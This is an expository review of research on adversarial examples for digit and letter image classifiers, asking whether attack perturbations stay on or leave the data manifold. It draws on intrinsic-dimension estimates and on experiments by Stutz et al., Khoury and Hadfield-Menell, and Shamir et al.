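# Adversarial examples and the data manifold: do perturbations that change a digit's strokes stay on it?

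## Data manifolds, adversarial examples and strokes in digit images

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier mislabels it, while its true label stays the same. The classifier is usually a neural network, a program that learns from labelled pictures to sort new ones into classes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) credits the discovery of adversarial examples both to them and to Biggio and colleagues, who made it independently in the same year. It also lists some later explanations: networks are too nonlinear, too linear, or trained on too few examples.

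Other explanations are geometric. Real images of a given kind make up a tiny part of all the pictures that a grid of pixels can show, and many researchers suppose that this part forms a thin surface, called the data manifold. If so, an attack might push an image off the surface into a region with no training examples, or it might move the image along the surface towards another class, as when erasing the left side of a 9's loop leaves a 7. Much of the evidence comes from digits, letters and drawn curves, where anyone can see whether a pen stroke has changed.

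### Digits as points in space

The standard digit images come from MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with light ink on a black background. With each pixel's brightness scaled to between 0 (black) and 1 (white), an image is a list of 784 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 784-dimensional space. A perturbation is the altered image minus the original, pixel by pixel, so it is the vector from the original image's point to the altered one's.

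The manifold hypothesis holds that real images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) call the hypothesis controversial but support it, and they repeat two observations in its favour. First, random pixels rarely form a meaningful picture, so real images must occupy a small part of the space. Second, a small transformation, such as a change of contrast, turns any image into a similar one, so real images are connected rather than isolated points. For a handwritten digit, such transformations include slanting it further, pressing harder or drawing a longer tail.

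Images of the ten digits may lie on separate surfaces. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) point out that one can probably turn any 2 into any other 2 through shapes that are all 2s, whereas turning a 2 into an 8 would produce shapes in between that are neither. They tested the idea with generative models, which turn a short list of random numbers (a point in the model's latent space) into an image. A model of the kind they used can only produce a connected set of images, so if the digits form separate pieces, ten models, one per digit, should beat a single model with the same computing budget. The ten models did better, scoring 13.5 against the single model's 19.1 on a measure where lower means closer to real images. Ten models that each learned from a random portion of the data scored 23.7, so the extra parameters do not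 account for the gain.

In this picture, each class has its own class manifold, so the 8s and the 9s occupy different pieces of the data manifold. The evidence is indirect and does not exclude narrow bridges between the pieces. A hurriedly written 4 that can be read as a 9 lies on such a bridge.

### How many dimensions the digits have

The intrinsic dimension of a surface is the number of independent directions in which a point can move along it. A crumpled sheet of paper has intrinsic dimension 2, although it sits in three-dimensional space. The codimension is the dimension of the surrounding space minus the intrinsic dimension, so the paper has codimension 1. If the digits had an intrinsic dimension of 16 in a pixel space of 784 dimensions, their codimension would be 768, and an image could leave the surface in 768 independent directions.

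Nobody knows the true dimension of the MNIST data manifold. The most common estimators use the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. On a surface of dimension k, the number of images within a distance r of a given image grows like r to the power k, so k can be estimated from how quickly the distances increase from the nearest neighbour to the second nearest and beyond. Pope and colleagues applied one such estimator to MNIST with 3, 5, 10 and 20 neighbours and obtained 7, 11, 12 and 13. To check the estimator, they ran it on pictures of dogs from a generative model in which only 10 input numbers could vary, and the estimate settled at about 10.

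For the digit 1 alone, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gives 8 to 11 as the accepted range for the intrinsic dimension. Six of the eight estimators it compares gave values between 7.9 and 13, and the other two gave 15.4 and 84.7. The thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) found that the estimate for this digit varies from 8 to 13 with the size of the neighbourhood. It attributes this to noise in the scanned digits, which adds dimensions at some scales and not at others.

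*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) reports far higher estimates, with 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. Its method uses a diffusion model, which is a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. Close to the manifold, the model's correction to a slightly noisy image points almost straight back to the manifold. Many such corrections around one image therefore span all the directions that lead off the manifold, and the number of remaining directions is the manifold's dimension. The paper also reports MNIST estimates of 13 to 14 from nearest neighbours, 38 from a method that fits small flat patches to the data, and 706 from one that fits a single flat surface to all of it.

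Stanczuk and colleagues' strongest argument is a test on artificial images with exactly 100 dimensions, where their diffusion method gave estimates of 98 and 100, while nearest-neighbour estimates were between 34 and 40. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, likewise treat their own nearest-neighbour figures as lower bounds, because the number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with the dimension. However, Stanczuk and colleagues report the highest value they found among many images of each digit, and their method may well count every faint variation of grey at the edge of a stroke as a separate direction. Whether such variations are part of what makes an image a 9 is partly a matter of definition.

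### Along the surface and at right angles to it

At any image on the manifold, the tangent directions are those in which a very small step stays on the manifold. The normal directions are those at right angles to every tangent direction. For an image of a 9, slightly thickening the stroke moves the image in a tangent direction, and lighting a single pixel in an empty corner moves it in a nearly normal direction.

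Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, describe how to split an arrow in pixel space into a tangent part and a normal part. The tangent part is the arrow's projection onto the tangent directions, and the normal part is the remainder. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up to the arrow's squared length, and each part accounts for a share of that total.

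In practice, the tangent directions have to be estimated. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) finds the principal directions in which an image's neighbours differ, and treats directions with almost no variation as leading off the manifold. Bordt and colleagues instead train a generative model and compute how its output changes when the latent variables change. A poor model or too few neighbours will distort any share calculated from these estimates.

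Curvature causes more trouble, because tangent directions describe only very small steps. From a point on a circle of radius 1, a step of length 1 along the tangent ends about 0.41 away from the circle, but a step of length 2 through the centre starts at right angles to the circle and ends on it.

Digits behave similarly. Suppose someone redraws the tail of a 9 a few pixels to the left, clear of its old position. The result is still a plausible handwritten 9, but about half of the perturbation's squared length is normal to the manifold. This is because the perturbation erases the old tail and adds a new one, and no very small change to the original stroke would have lit the new tail's pixels.

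### Attacks and norm budgets

Salvatore and colleagues give the usual formal definition of an attack. For an image x with correct class c, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ of size at most ε, the norm budget, such that the network's most probable class for x + δ is not c. This definition does not require the altered image's true label to remain c. Researchers rely on a small ε to keep it unchanged.

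Size can mean several things. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three norms in common use:

- L0 is the number of pixels that change.
- L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel.

Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of exactly 1 under all three metrics. Carlini and Wagner add that none of them is a perfect measure of what people perceive as similar.

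The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their work. It relies on the classifier's loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The attack starts from a random point within the budget. At each step it computes, for every pixel, whether more or less brightness would raise the loss, shifts the pixel by a fixed amount α in that direction, and pulls back any pixel that has overshot the budget:

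xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here y is the correct label, ∇L contains the slope of the loss with respect to each of the 784 pixels, and Π is the operation that pulls the image back. For MNIST the authors used an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. The formula keeps only the sign of each slope, so a pixel in an empty corner moves as far in one step as a pixel in the middle of a stroke, if its slope is not zero. This alone makes the perturbation likely to spread over the whole picture.

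PGD in this form is an ordinary attack that can change any pixel within the budget. An on-manifold attack must also keep the result on the manifold or an estimate of it, for instance by changing a generative model's latent variables instead of the pixels.

### Four questions that often run together

The claim that an adversarial example is "on the manifold" can answer any of these:

1. Is the altered image on the data manifold, so that it could pass for a real image of some class?
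2. Is it on the manifold of its own class?
3. Does the perturbation point along the manifold, with a large tangent part?
4. Has the true label changed?

The answers do not go together, as a few changes to a handwritten 9 show.

| Change to a 9 | On the data manifold? | On the manifold of 9s? | Perturbation mostly tangent? | True label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke slightly thicker | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
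| Tail redrawn clear of its old position | Yes | Yes | No, about half at most | No |
| Faint speckle over the whole image | No | No | No | No |
| Part of the loop erased, leaving a clear 7 | Yes | No | Not necessarily | Yes |

The erased loop causes the most confusion. A network that classifies the result as a 7 is right, so the image is not an adversarial example, however small the edit. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, exclude such cases by definition, because they require the network to get an on-manifold adversarial example wrong while the original label is still the most probable one under the true distribution of the data. That is the right requirement, but nobody has access to the true distribution of handwriting, so in practice a human reader or a model of each class has to stand in for it.

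The answer also depends on what "on" means. In the strictest sense it means zero distance from the surface, which makes the off-manifold view true almost by definition. A low-dimensional surface has no volume in pixel space, so almost any change that does not follow the surface leaves it. Even storing a picture in 256 levels of grey can move it by up to 0.055 in L2. Stutz and colleagues similarly point out that certain background pixels in images of letters and digits are always black, so an attack that changes them produces an image with zero probability under the data distribution.

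In a looser sense, an image is on the manifold if it is close to it, but there is no agreed threshold for how close. Real digits also lie some distance from any surface fitted to them, so their typical distance from it is a natural reference.

The remaining sense is high probability density, or how common an image is. A 2 with an extravagant loop may lie exactly on the manifold of 2s but have low density because few people write it that way. Density is still related to distance, however. Stanczuk and colleagues prove that when a very small amount of noise is added to the data, the density near the manifold rises fastest toward the manifold. So very close to the manifold, lower density mostly reflects greater distance from it, though among equally close images it reflects rarity.

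### The two positions

The dispute takes its vocabulary from Szegedy and colleagues, who suggested that adversarial examples are low-probability "pockets" in the manifold that random sampling around an image would rarely find. They meant "the manifold represented by the network", which is not clearly the data manifold. Later authors were less careful about this distinction. Both the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) and *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) place the pockets in the data manifold, while Stutz and colleagues describe them as pockets of the classification surface.

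Szegedy and colleagues also compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a random draw practically never hits one. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that the analogy doesn't explain why training would give a network such a strange decision rule. According to the 2018 survey, later work also refuted the idea that adversarial examples occupy small regions, and proposed that they fill large, high-dimensional ones. The survey separately lists the hypothesis that they lie off the data manifold.

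The strong form of the off-manifold view is that ordinary attacks always leave the manifold, nearly at right angles. Stutz and colleagues come close to this when they write that adversarial examples have "zero probability" under the data distribution. The weak form is only that most of a typical perturbation is normal to the manifold. Both forms allow that a deliberate search can find on-manifold adversarial examples, and Stutz and colleagues construct some. The view is still current. *GeoDetect* (2026), a method for detecting attacks on models that link images with text, relies on a result that attacks suppress the tangent components and amplify the normal ones. That result concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers such a model converts its inputs into, and it need not hold for pixels.

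The strong on-manifold view is that an adversarial perturbation is essentially a stroke edit, which adds, removes, opens, closes or moves part of a pen stroke. On this view, a person could have written the altered digit. The weak view is only that the part of the perturbation tangent to the manifold is larger than expected by chance.

The two weak forms can both be true, and some arithmetic shows how easily. Take a perturbation in a random direction in a space of D dimensions. Turn the axes so that the first k of them span the tangent directions. No axis is special to a random arrow, so each receives on average 1/D of the squared length, and the tangent part receives k/D. With k = 16, a little above the nearest-neighbour estimates, and D = 784, chance gives 2%. It varies little from one random arrow to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Now suppose that an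 experiment finds a tangent share of 10%. That is five times chance and no accident. It also means that 90% of the squared length is normal. Each camp could print the number as a success. (Later experiments measure the actual share on digits.)

The verdict "five times chance" depends on k, about which the published estimates disagree so widely.

| Assumed dimension k | Where the figure comes from | Chance share k/784 | A 10% share compared with chance |
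|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | MNIST, 3 nearest neighbours | 0.9% | 11 times |
| 13 | MNIST, 20 nearest neighbours | 1.7% | 6 times |
| 38 | MNIST, small flat patches | 4.8% | 2.1 times |
| 66 | Digit 1, diffusion model | 8.4% | 1.2 times |
| 152 | Digit 9, diffusion model | 19.4% | 0.5 times |

If the diffusion estimate for the digit 9 is right, a share of 10% would mean the attack avoids the manifold's directions. A larger k should raise the measured share too, because the perturbation then has more tangent directions to fall into. A fair comparison therefore uses the same k for the measurement and the baseline.

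The chance level also depends on whether a paper reports a ratio of lengths or of squared lengths. Bordt and colleagues use lengths, so their chance level is the square root of k/D, which is 14% for k = 16 and D = 784. A figure of 10% on their scale would therefore be below chance.

Another weakness of the baseline is that its random perturbations are spread over the whole image, regardless of where the ink is. Suppose that all 16 tangent directions involve only the 200 pixels on and around a digit's strokes. A random perturbation confined to those pixels would have an expected tangent share of 16/200, or 8%, even if it had nothing to do with the digit's shape. Most of the excess over 2% might then come from location alone. A better control would scatter the same pixel changes at random over the same part of the image.

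### What a stroke edit costs

Whether an attack can edit a stroke depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. Opening a loop takes erasing a piece of stroke about two pixels thick and eight pixels long, which means changing 16 pixels from white (1) to black (0). This change has an L0 norm of 16, an L2 norm of 4 and an L-infinity norm of 1. Changing 64 pixels by half would also give an L2 norm of 4. The L-infinity norm of erasing a stroke is 1 however long the stroke is.

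An L-infinity budget of 0.3 cannot erase a white stroke on a black background, even though it allows a large total change. If all 784 pixels change by 0.3, the L2 length of the perturbation is 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, more than twice the length needed for the erased piece. But a white pixel can fall only to 0.7 and a black one can rise only to 0.3, so a stroke that had a contrast of 1 with its background keeps a contrast of at least 0.4 and remains legible. A white stroke can vanish only when the budget reaches 0.5, and Mądry and colleagues note that anyone who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Smaller budgets allow some edits, because the edges of strokes are already grey and a faint join of brightness 0.3 can disappear altogether. Still, if an experiment finds no full stroke edits at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, that result follows from the budget.

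L0 has the opposite effect. It counts a changed pixel the same whether the change is slight or complete, so making smaller changes to the same pixels doesn't reduce the L0 distance. Carlini and Wagner attacked an undefended MNIST network, aiming each digit at a chosen wrong class. Their L0 attack changed an average of 8.5 pixels when the target was the easiest of the nine wrong classes and 33 when it was the hardest, and the changes were visible. Their L2 attack needed a length of only 1.36 to 2.60, equivalent to fully flipping two to seven pixels, and almost all of its results looked the same as the originals. The perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found for some of their digit networks had an L2 length of about 1.6 to 1.8, equivalent to roughly three flipped pixels.

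So the smallest L2 attacks on an undefended network are too small to redraw much of a digit, whatever their direction. Stroke edits can become possible when a network is harder to mislead, because the attack then has to make larger changes. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples still had quite good accuracy at an L2 budget of 4.5, which is enough to flip 20 pixels. They remark that changes of this size were large enough to confuse a person.

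## Letters and digits whose manifold is known or estimated

The main experimental case for the off-manifold view comes from Stutz and colleagues, who ran ordinary attacks on artificial letters and handwritten digits and measured how far the results lay from the manifold. They knew the manifold of the letters because they had written the program that draws them, but they had to estimate the manifold of the digits.

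### The images and the attack

The artificial set, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Each letter in each typeface appears in 112 versions with a random shift, shear, scale and rotation (up to 90 degrees either way), for a total of 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each transformation has six parameters (two for the shift, two for the shear, and one each for the scale and the rotation), so the possible versions of an A in one typeface form a six-dimensional sheet in pixel space. The class manifold of the As consists of 1,000 such sheets, each with a codimension of 778.

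The handwritten digits came from EMNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but is larger, with 240,000 training digits and 40,000 test digits. The classifiers were small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in the image.

The attack was a variant of PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. It took at most 40 steps from each of five random starting points and stopped as soon as the network's label changed.

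### Measuring the distance to the manifold

On FONTS, the authors searched for the point on the manifold nearest to each attacked image. They kept the letter and typeface fixed and adjusted the six transformation numbers, step by step, until the drawn letter was as close as possible to the attacked image in L2. They used the remaining L2 distance as the distance to the manifold. The search almost always returned the original image, and the distance was nearly equal to the length of the perturbation, so they concluded that the attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

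EMNIST has no such program, so they replaced the manifold around each digit with a flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours. They found the combination of directions within this surface that was closest to the perturbation, and took the length of the remainder as the distance. This distance was again close to the perturbation's full length. *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) reports the same result when the surface passes through the neighbours' average instead of the original digit.

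The EMNIST procedure fits the perturbation rather than the attacked image, because the perturbation is so short that the original and attacked images would have almost the same projection. It therefore measures the perturbation's direction and doesn't test whether the attacked image could pass for a real digit.

A perturbation's distance from the manifold can also be "nearly equal" to its length when part of it runs along the manifold. If 10% of its squared length ran along the manifold, the distance would still be √0.9, or 95%, of its length. A random perturbation would have an expected 50/784, or 6.4%, of its squared length along a 50-dimensional manifold, which gives a distance of about 97% of its length. The published histograms are good evidence that most of the adversarial perturbation is normal to the manifold, but they can't settle whether the tangent part is larger than chance because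 they compare adversarial examples only with test images and on-manifold adversarial examples, not with random perturbations.

Keeping the letter fixed also matters. Suppose an attack fades the bottom bar of an E from 1 to 0.7, the most that the budget allows, as part of a stroke edit that would turn the E into an F. No shift, shear, scaling or rotation makes one bar of an E fainter than the others, so the search would return roughly the original E, and the distance would nearly equal the perturbation's length. Random speckle would give the same result. Letting the search choose an F would not shorten the distance in this case, because the image is still much closer to the E, but comparing the image's distance to the nearest F before and after the attack would show that it had moved towards an F. (A later experiment with drawn curves extends this test.) Because the typeface is also fixed,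 an image that has drifted towards a slightly bolder typeface counts as off the manifold, even if it is close to one of the other 999 sheets for the same letter.

The pictures are better evidence than the distances against the idea that the perturbations fade bars. Stutz (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, shows the perturbations with increased contrast and describes them as "(seemingly) random noise patterns".

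Two features of the attack probably bias the result towards the off-manifold view. The first is that it can change each pixel by at most 0.3. Moving a sharp edge by 0.3 of a pixel uses up that limit, so the attack could not have shifted a letter any further along its manifold, even if that had been the best way to fool the network. The second is that it starts from a random point. Random noise is almost entirely normal to a six-dimensional manifold, and an attack that stops at the first change of label may keep much of that noise. Both objections are weaker for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which has no limit per pixel and penalises longer perturbations. Stutz and colleagues tried it on both datasets, and its results also appeared to leave the manifold.

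The authors' more intuitive argument, that an image with a changed background pixel has zero probability, is weaker. If a scanner adds 0.01 to the brightness of one corner pixel, the scan of an ordinary 8 also has zero probability under a distribution in which that pixel is always black. Once the distribution allows for such noise, the probability is no longer zero, and the useful comparison is between the sizes of the perturbation and the noise.

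### Why an attack would leave at a right angle

Stutz also gives a theoretical reason, which he credits to Hein, to expect a right angle. A well-trained network has a loss close to zero on nearly all real images. If the loss were exactly constant on the manifold around an image x, its slope would be zero in every tangent direction. The gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase, would then be normal to the manifold.

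This holds only for the gradient at x. PGD usually steps along the sign of the gradient, and replacing each entry of a normal vector with its sign can produce a vector that is no longer normal to the manifold. The loss also cannot be constant near an image if a short move along the manifold leads to a letter that the network misclassifies, and the same paper reports many such letters.

The argument needs only one normal direction. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, consider what happens when there are hundreds. They surround each class manifold with a tube that contains every point within a distance ε of it. To resist all attacks of that size, a classifier must classify every point in the tube correctly, but ordinary training images all lie on the manifold itself. Adversarial training covers more of the tube because it includes a ball of radius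 ε around each training image.

These balls still miss nearly all of the tube when the codimension is high. At any point of a FONTS sheet, the tube's cross-section is a 778-dimensional ball, and 99.96% of that ball's volume lies in the outermost 1% of its radius (since 0.99^778 is about 0.0004). At a distance of 0.99ε from the sheet, the ball around a training image extends only 0.14ε parallel to the sheet, so the training images would have to be very close together to cover the tube there.

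Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. For a manifold of dimension k in d-dimensional space, with a fixed number of training images, the share of the tube that the balls cover is at most proportional to

(2π / (d − k))^(k/2)

when the codimension d − k is large. Their exact bound, evaluated for a six-dimensional sheet, falls by a factor of about 4.5 million when the codimension rises from 1 to 778.

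They tested the idea on two flat squares a distance of 2 apart, with enough training points for balls of radius 1 around them to cover both squares. After adversarial training with a budget of 1, attacks smaller than 1 still fooled the network, and they became easier as the number of dimensions grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training point, made no errors. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 6,498 helped the network, but it still did worse than the nearest-neighbour classifier.

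A second artificial dataset, CIRCLES, consists of two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, one for each class. The circles lie in a plane, and the authors added dimensions in which every data point is zero. Ordinary networks became easier to fool as the codimension grew. This can happen because a weight that multiplies an input of zero has no effect on the training loss, so training leaves it at its random initial value, and the network responds arbitrarily when an attack makes that input non-zero. Pixels that are always black in digit images could have a similar effect, although a convolutional network applies the same filters to the strokes, so training does adjust their weights.

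Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then generated perturbations with a single-step gradient attack and measured the angle between each one and the normal directions. The last column below gives the share expected for random perturbations, which follows from the geometry of a sphere.

| Codimension of the circles | Attacks within 10° of normal | Random perturbations within 10° of normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
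| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The paper presents these figures as evidence that attacks are well aligned with the normal directions. This is true at codimensions 1 and 10, but at 100 the excess over chance is small, and at 500 the attacks point along the circle more often than random noise would. The number of dimensions is therefore enough to explain the near-right angles where the codimension is closest to that of digit images. At codimension 1, the only normal direction is the radius, which is also the shortest way to the other circle. A perturbation can thus be normal to its own class manifold because it points straight toward another class, as with the fading bar of the E.

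The codimension argument shows how much room there is off the manifold, but the form of an attack also depends on the classifier. On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier by moving each image away from its neighbours in the correct class and towards those in other classes. The images began to look like the target digits. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell judge that most people would read one of them as an 8, while the robust network of Mądry and colleagues classified it as a 0 with a confidence of 0.91. The resemblance is partly a result of the method, which moves images towards real images of other digits. Still, a successful attack does not have to look like noise, even when the codimension is high.

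*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) repeats the codimension argument and proposes a change to adversarial training. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* cites Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, and Stutz and colleagues, as showing that adversarial examples leave the manifold. It also notes that such work used synthetic data and small datasets.

### An attack that has to stay on the manifold

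If ordinary attacks leave the manifold because that is easier, it should still be possible to fool a network without leaving. To find out, Stutz and colleagues changed what the attacker controls. On FONTS, the attack could adjust only the six transformation numbers. For EMNIST they trained a generative model for each digit, with an encoder that compresses an image into ten latent numbers and a decoder that turns ten numbers back into an image. The attack then has three steps:

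1. The encoder converts the image x into its latent code z.
2. The attack looks for a change ζ to the code, with no entry larger than 0.3, that maximises the classifier's loss on the decoded image.
3. The decoder turns z + ζ into the altered image.

Later latent-space attacks vary this scheme. A small latent change can have a large effect on the pixels. In one of Stutz's examples, the largest change to the latent code was 0.16 and the largest change to a pixel was 0.99, more than three times the largest change the ordinary attack could make. Some of the pixel change may be reconstruction error, because a decoder rarely reproduces the original image exactly.

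The attack succeeded on both datasets, though on-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to obtain than ordinary ones. On FONTS, they were recognisably shifted, sheared or rotated letters. On EMNIST, many changed the boldness or details of a digit, and one removed the tail of a handwritten 8, a stroke edit that left the digit legible but made the network misclassify it. Ordinary adversarial examples usually involve a smaller change in pixel space, which Stutz offers as an explanation for why attacks that are free to leave the manifold do so. If so, these attacks produce speckle rather than stroke edits partly because speckle requires a smaller pixel change.

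For such an image to count as an on-manifold adversarial example, the correct label y must remain the most probable one. In symbols,

p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′,

where x̃ is the altered image and p is the true distribution of the data.

To meet this condition, the authors used a separate model for each class and assumed that whatever the model of 8s produces is an 8. This assumption is not entirely safe even on FONTS, because the program may rotate letters by 90 degrees, and an H on its side looks much like an I with serifs. When they trained one model on all the classes together, the attack sometimes crossed into another class, even when the latent change was limited to 0.1.

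Another weakness of the learned models is that some of their outputs are not convincing letters. Stutz points to an irregular A, produced by a model trained on FONTS, as an example that is not strictly on the true manifold. If a network misclassifies such a shape, a flaw in the decoder may be the cause. The FONTS attack that used the drawing program itself avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that on-manifold adversarial examples exist.

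### What more training data changes

Stutz and colleagues also present evidence that does not depend on measuring distances. They trained networks on sets of 250 to 40,000 images, five networks for each size, and ran both attacks on all of them. As the training set grew and the test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often. This trend was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The ordinary attack's success rate hardly changed, except in networks given adversarial training.

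Training on more letters did not make ordinary adversarial examples rarer, as it should have if they were simply unusual letters that the network had not learned to read. This substantially supports the off-manifold view. However, a perturbation budget of 0.3 is so large that the success rate sometimes had little room to vary. In networks without convolutional layers, it stayed near 100% whatever the test error, which can hide differences in how large a perturbation the attack needs. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, measuring the average perturbation size instead led to the same conclusion.

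Training networks on on-manifold examples with their correct labels markedly reduced test error on FONTS, especially with few training images. The gain was smaller on EMNIST, where the models only approximated the manifold, and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. It came back when worst-case shifts, rotations and other simple transformations replaced the learned models. The single model for all classes sometimes produced examples with the wrong label, and training on its examples raised test error slightly.

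On FONTS, a network adversarially trained on ordinary examples needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of normal training. Stutz attributes this to the noise patterns, which the network has to learn to ignore in addition to learning the letters.

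## Splitting a digit's perturbation into on-manifold and off-manifold parts

Stutz and colleagues measured how far attacks leave the manifold but did not examine the small part of each perturbation that runs along it. Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel examined that part for handwritten digits in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021, revised 2022). They split each perturbation into a tangent part and a normal part and visualized both. The tangent parts looked like stroke edits, such as opening the loops of an 8 to make a 2. Shamir and colleagues still argue for the off-manifold view because the tangent parts had little effect on the network.

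### The dimpled manifold model

A network's decision boundary is the set of points where its answer changes from one class to another. Shamir and colleagues consider the usual picture of this boundary misleading. In that picture, the boundary runs halfway between the clusters of two classes, so an attack has to move an image towards the other class. They object that this doesn't explain why attacks need only tiny changes, or why the changes look nothing like the other class.

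Shamir and colleagues picture the data manifold as a flat sheet floating at half height in a room, with red and blue training images scattered across it. They propose that training produces a nearly horizontal boundary that stays close to the whole sheet, passing just under the red images and just over the blue ones, although vertical walls through the sheet would also separate the colours. An attack on a red image then only has to push it down slightly, at a right angle to the sheet.

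They divide training into two phases. In the first, the clinging phase, the boundary moves closer to the sheet. An untrained network's boundary is random, so it may start far above the sheet in some places and far below it in others. Where it starts far above, the red images are on the wrong side and push it down, while the blue images are already on the right side and exert almost no push. Where it starts far below, the blue images push it up. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary develops shallow bulges, down around the red images and up around the blue ones.

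The model also predicts that the network's output changes steeply at right angles to the manifold. Let g be the output at some point on the sheet, positive for red, and let s be the rate at which the output rises with height above the sheet. At height h the output is roughly g + s·h. The boundary is where this equals zero, so its height is

h = −g / s

If g is 5 and s is 50, the boundary is 0.1 below the image. A steeper slope gives shallower dimples. Shamir and colleagues argue that shallow dimples make training easier, because the boundary does not have to bend sharply between neighbouring red and blue images.

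This argument is incomplete, because the boundary crosses the sheet wherever g is zero, whatever the value of s. The network therefore still has to learn a g that changes sign between each red image and its blue neighbours. A steep slope can help if the sheet is curved, because the sheet then rises and falls, and an output that increases with height will vary across it.

An experiment by Shamir and colleagues fits this reading. They generated artificial data with 128 intrinsic dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space and compared the length of a single attack step with the length of its component tangent to the manifold. On flat data the two lengths were almost equal (a ratio of 1.0001), so the attack stayed on the manifold. On two curved manifolds the step was 33 and 18 times as long as its tangent component, compared with 4.9 times for a step in a random direction.

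The evidence for the two phases is weaker. With data on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three, they could draw the boundary, which moved close to the data in the first few passes through the training set and then began to bulge. For CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, they trained a network to separate the even-numbered classes from the odd-numbered ones and measured the average distance from 100 images to the boundary after each pass. The distance fell at first and then stayed about the same. The model predicts this pattern, but a boundary that approached the images along the manifold would have produced it too.

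### The digit experiment

For MNIST, the classifier was a fully connected network, in which every pixel feeds into every unit of the first layer. It had two hidden layers of 256 units and an accuracy of 98%. Each digit went through five steps:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, turns the digit into 16 numbers.
2. Changing one of these numbers very slightly and decoding the result gives a slightly different digit. Subtracting the unchanged reconstruction leaves a picture of the difference. The 16 pictures made in this way span the estimated tangent directions.
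3. A PGD attack with an L2 budget of 2 takes up to 50 steps of length 0.04 and stops as soon as the label changes.
4. The combination of the 16 pictures that comes closest to the perturbation is its tangent part, and the remainder is its normal part.
5. Each part is added to the digit on its own, from zero to full strength, to see how it changes the network's outputs.

The choice of L2 affects what the pictures look like because the attack changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, whereas an L-infinity attack usually uses only the gradient's sign. According to Shamir and colleagues, most of the L2 attack's changes therefore fall within the object, especially around its edges.

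They describe the tangent parts of five perturbations of digits.

| Change of class | What the tangent part does |
|---|---|
| 8 to 2 | Darkens a segment of each loop, which would open both |
| 9 to 7 | Darkens the lower part of the ring |
| 6 to 0 | Closes the circle of the 6 |
| 2 to 3 | Darkens the left side of the loop, moves two lines at the bottom apart and removes a short protrusion |
| 8 to 1 | Fills the upper loop with white to make a solid vertical line |

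The normal parts were much harder to interpret, but each one alone was almost enough to change the network's answer, while the tangent parts barely altered the outputs. Shamir and colleagues compared how far the tangent part and the whole perturbation moved the gap between the outputs for the new and original classes. On MNIST, the tangent part accounted for 8% of the movement.

The normal part only "almost" succeeded partly because the attack stops as soon as the label changes. The whole perturbation therefore barely crosses the boundary, and removing even a small part of it leaves the image short of it.

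### How much of the perturbation is tangent

On average, an MNIST perturbation was 3.68 times as long as its tangent part, so the tangent part had about 27% of the perturbation's length, or 7.4% of its squared length. With 16 tangent directions among 784, a random perturbation would typically be about 7 times as long as its tangent part, which would have about 2% of the squared length. The measured 7.4% is about 3.6 times as large.

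The perturbations were at an angle of about 74 degrees to the manifold, while random noise would be at about 82. They were mostly perpendicular to it, as the off-manifold view holds, but less so than noise would be. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio was lower than expected. They suggest that MNIST resembles their flat artificial data, because a linear classifier can already separate the digits well.

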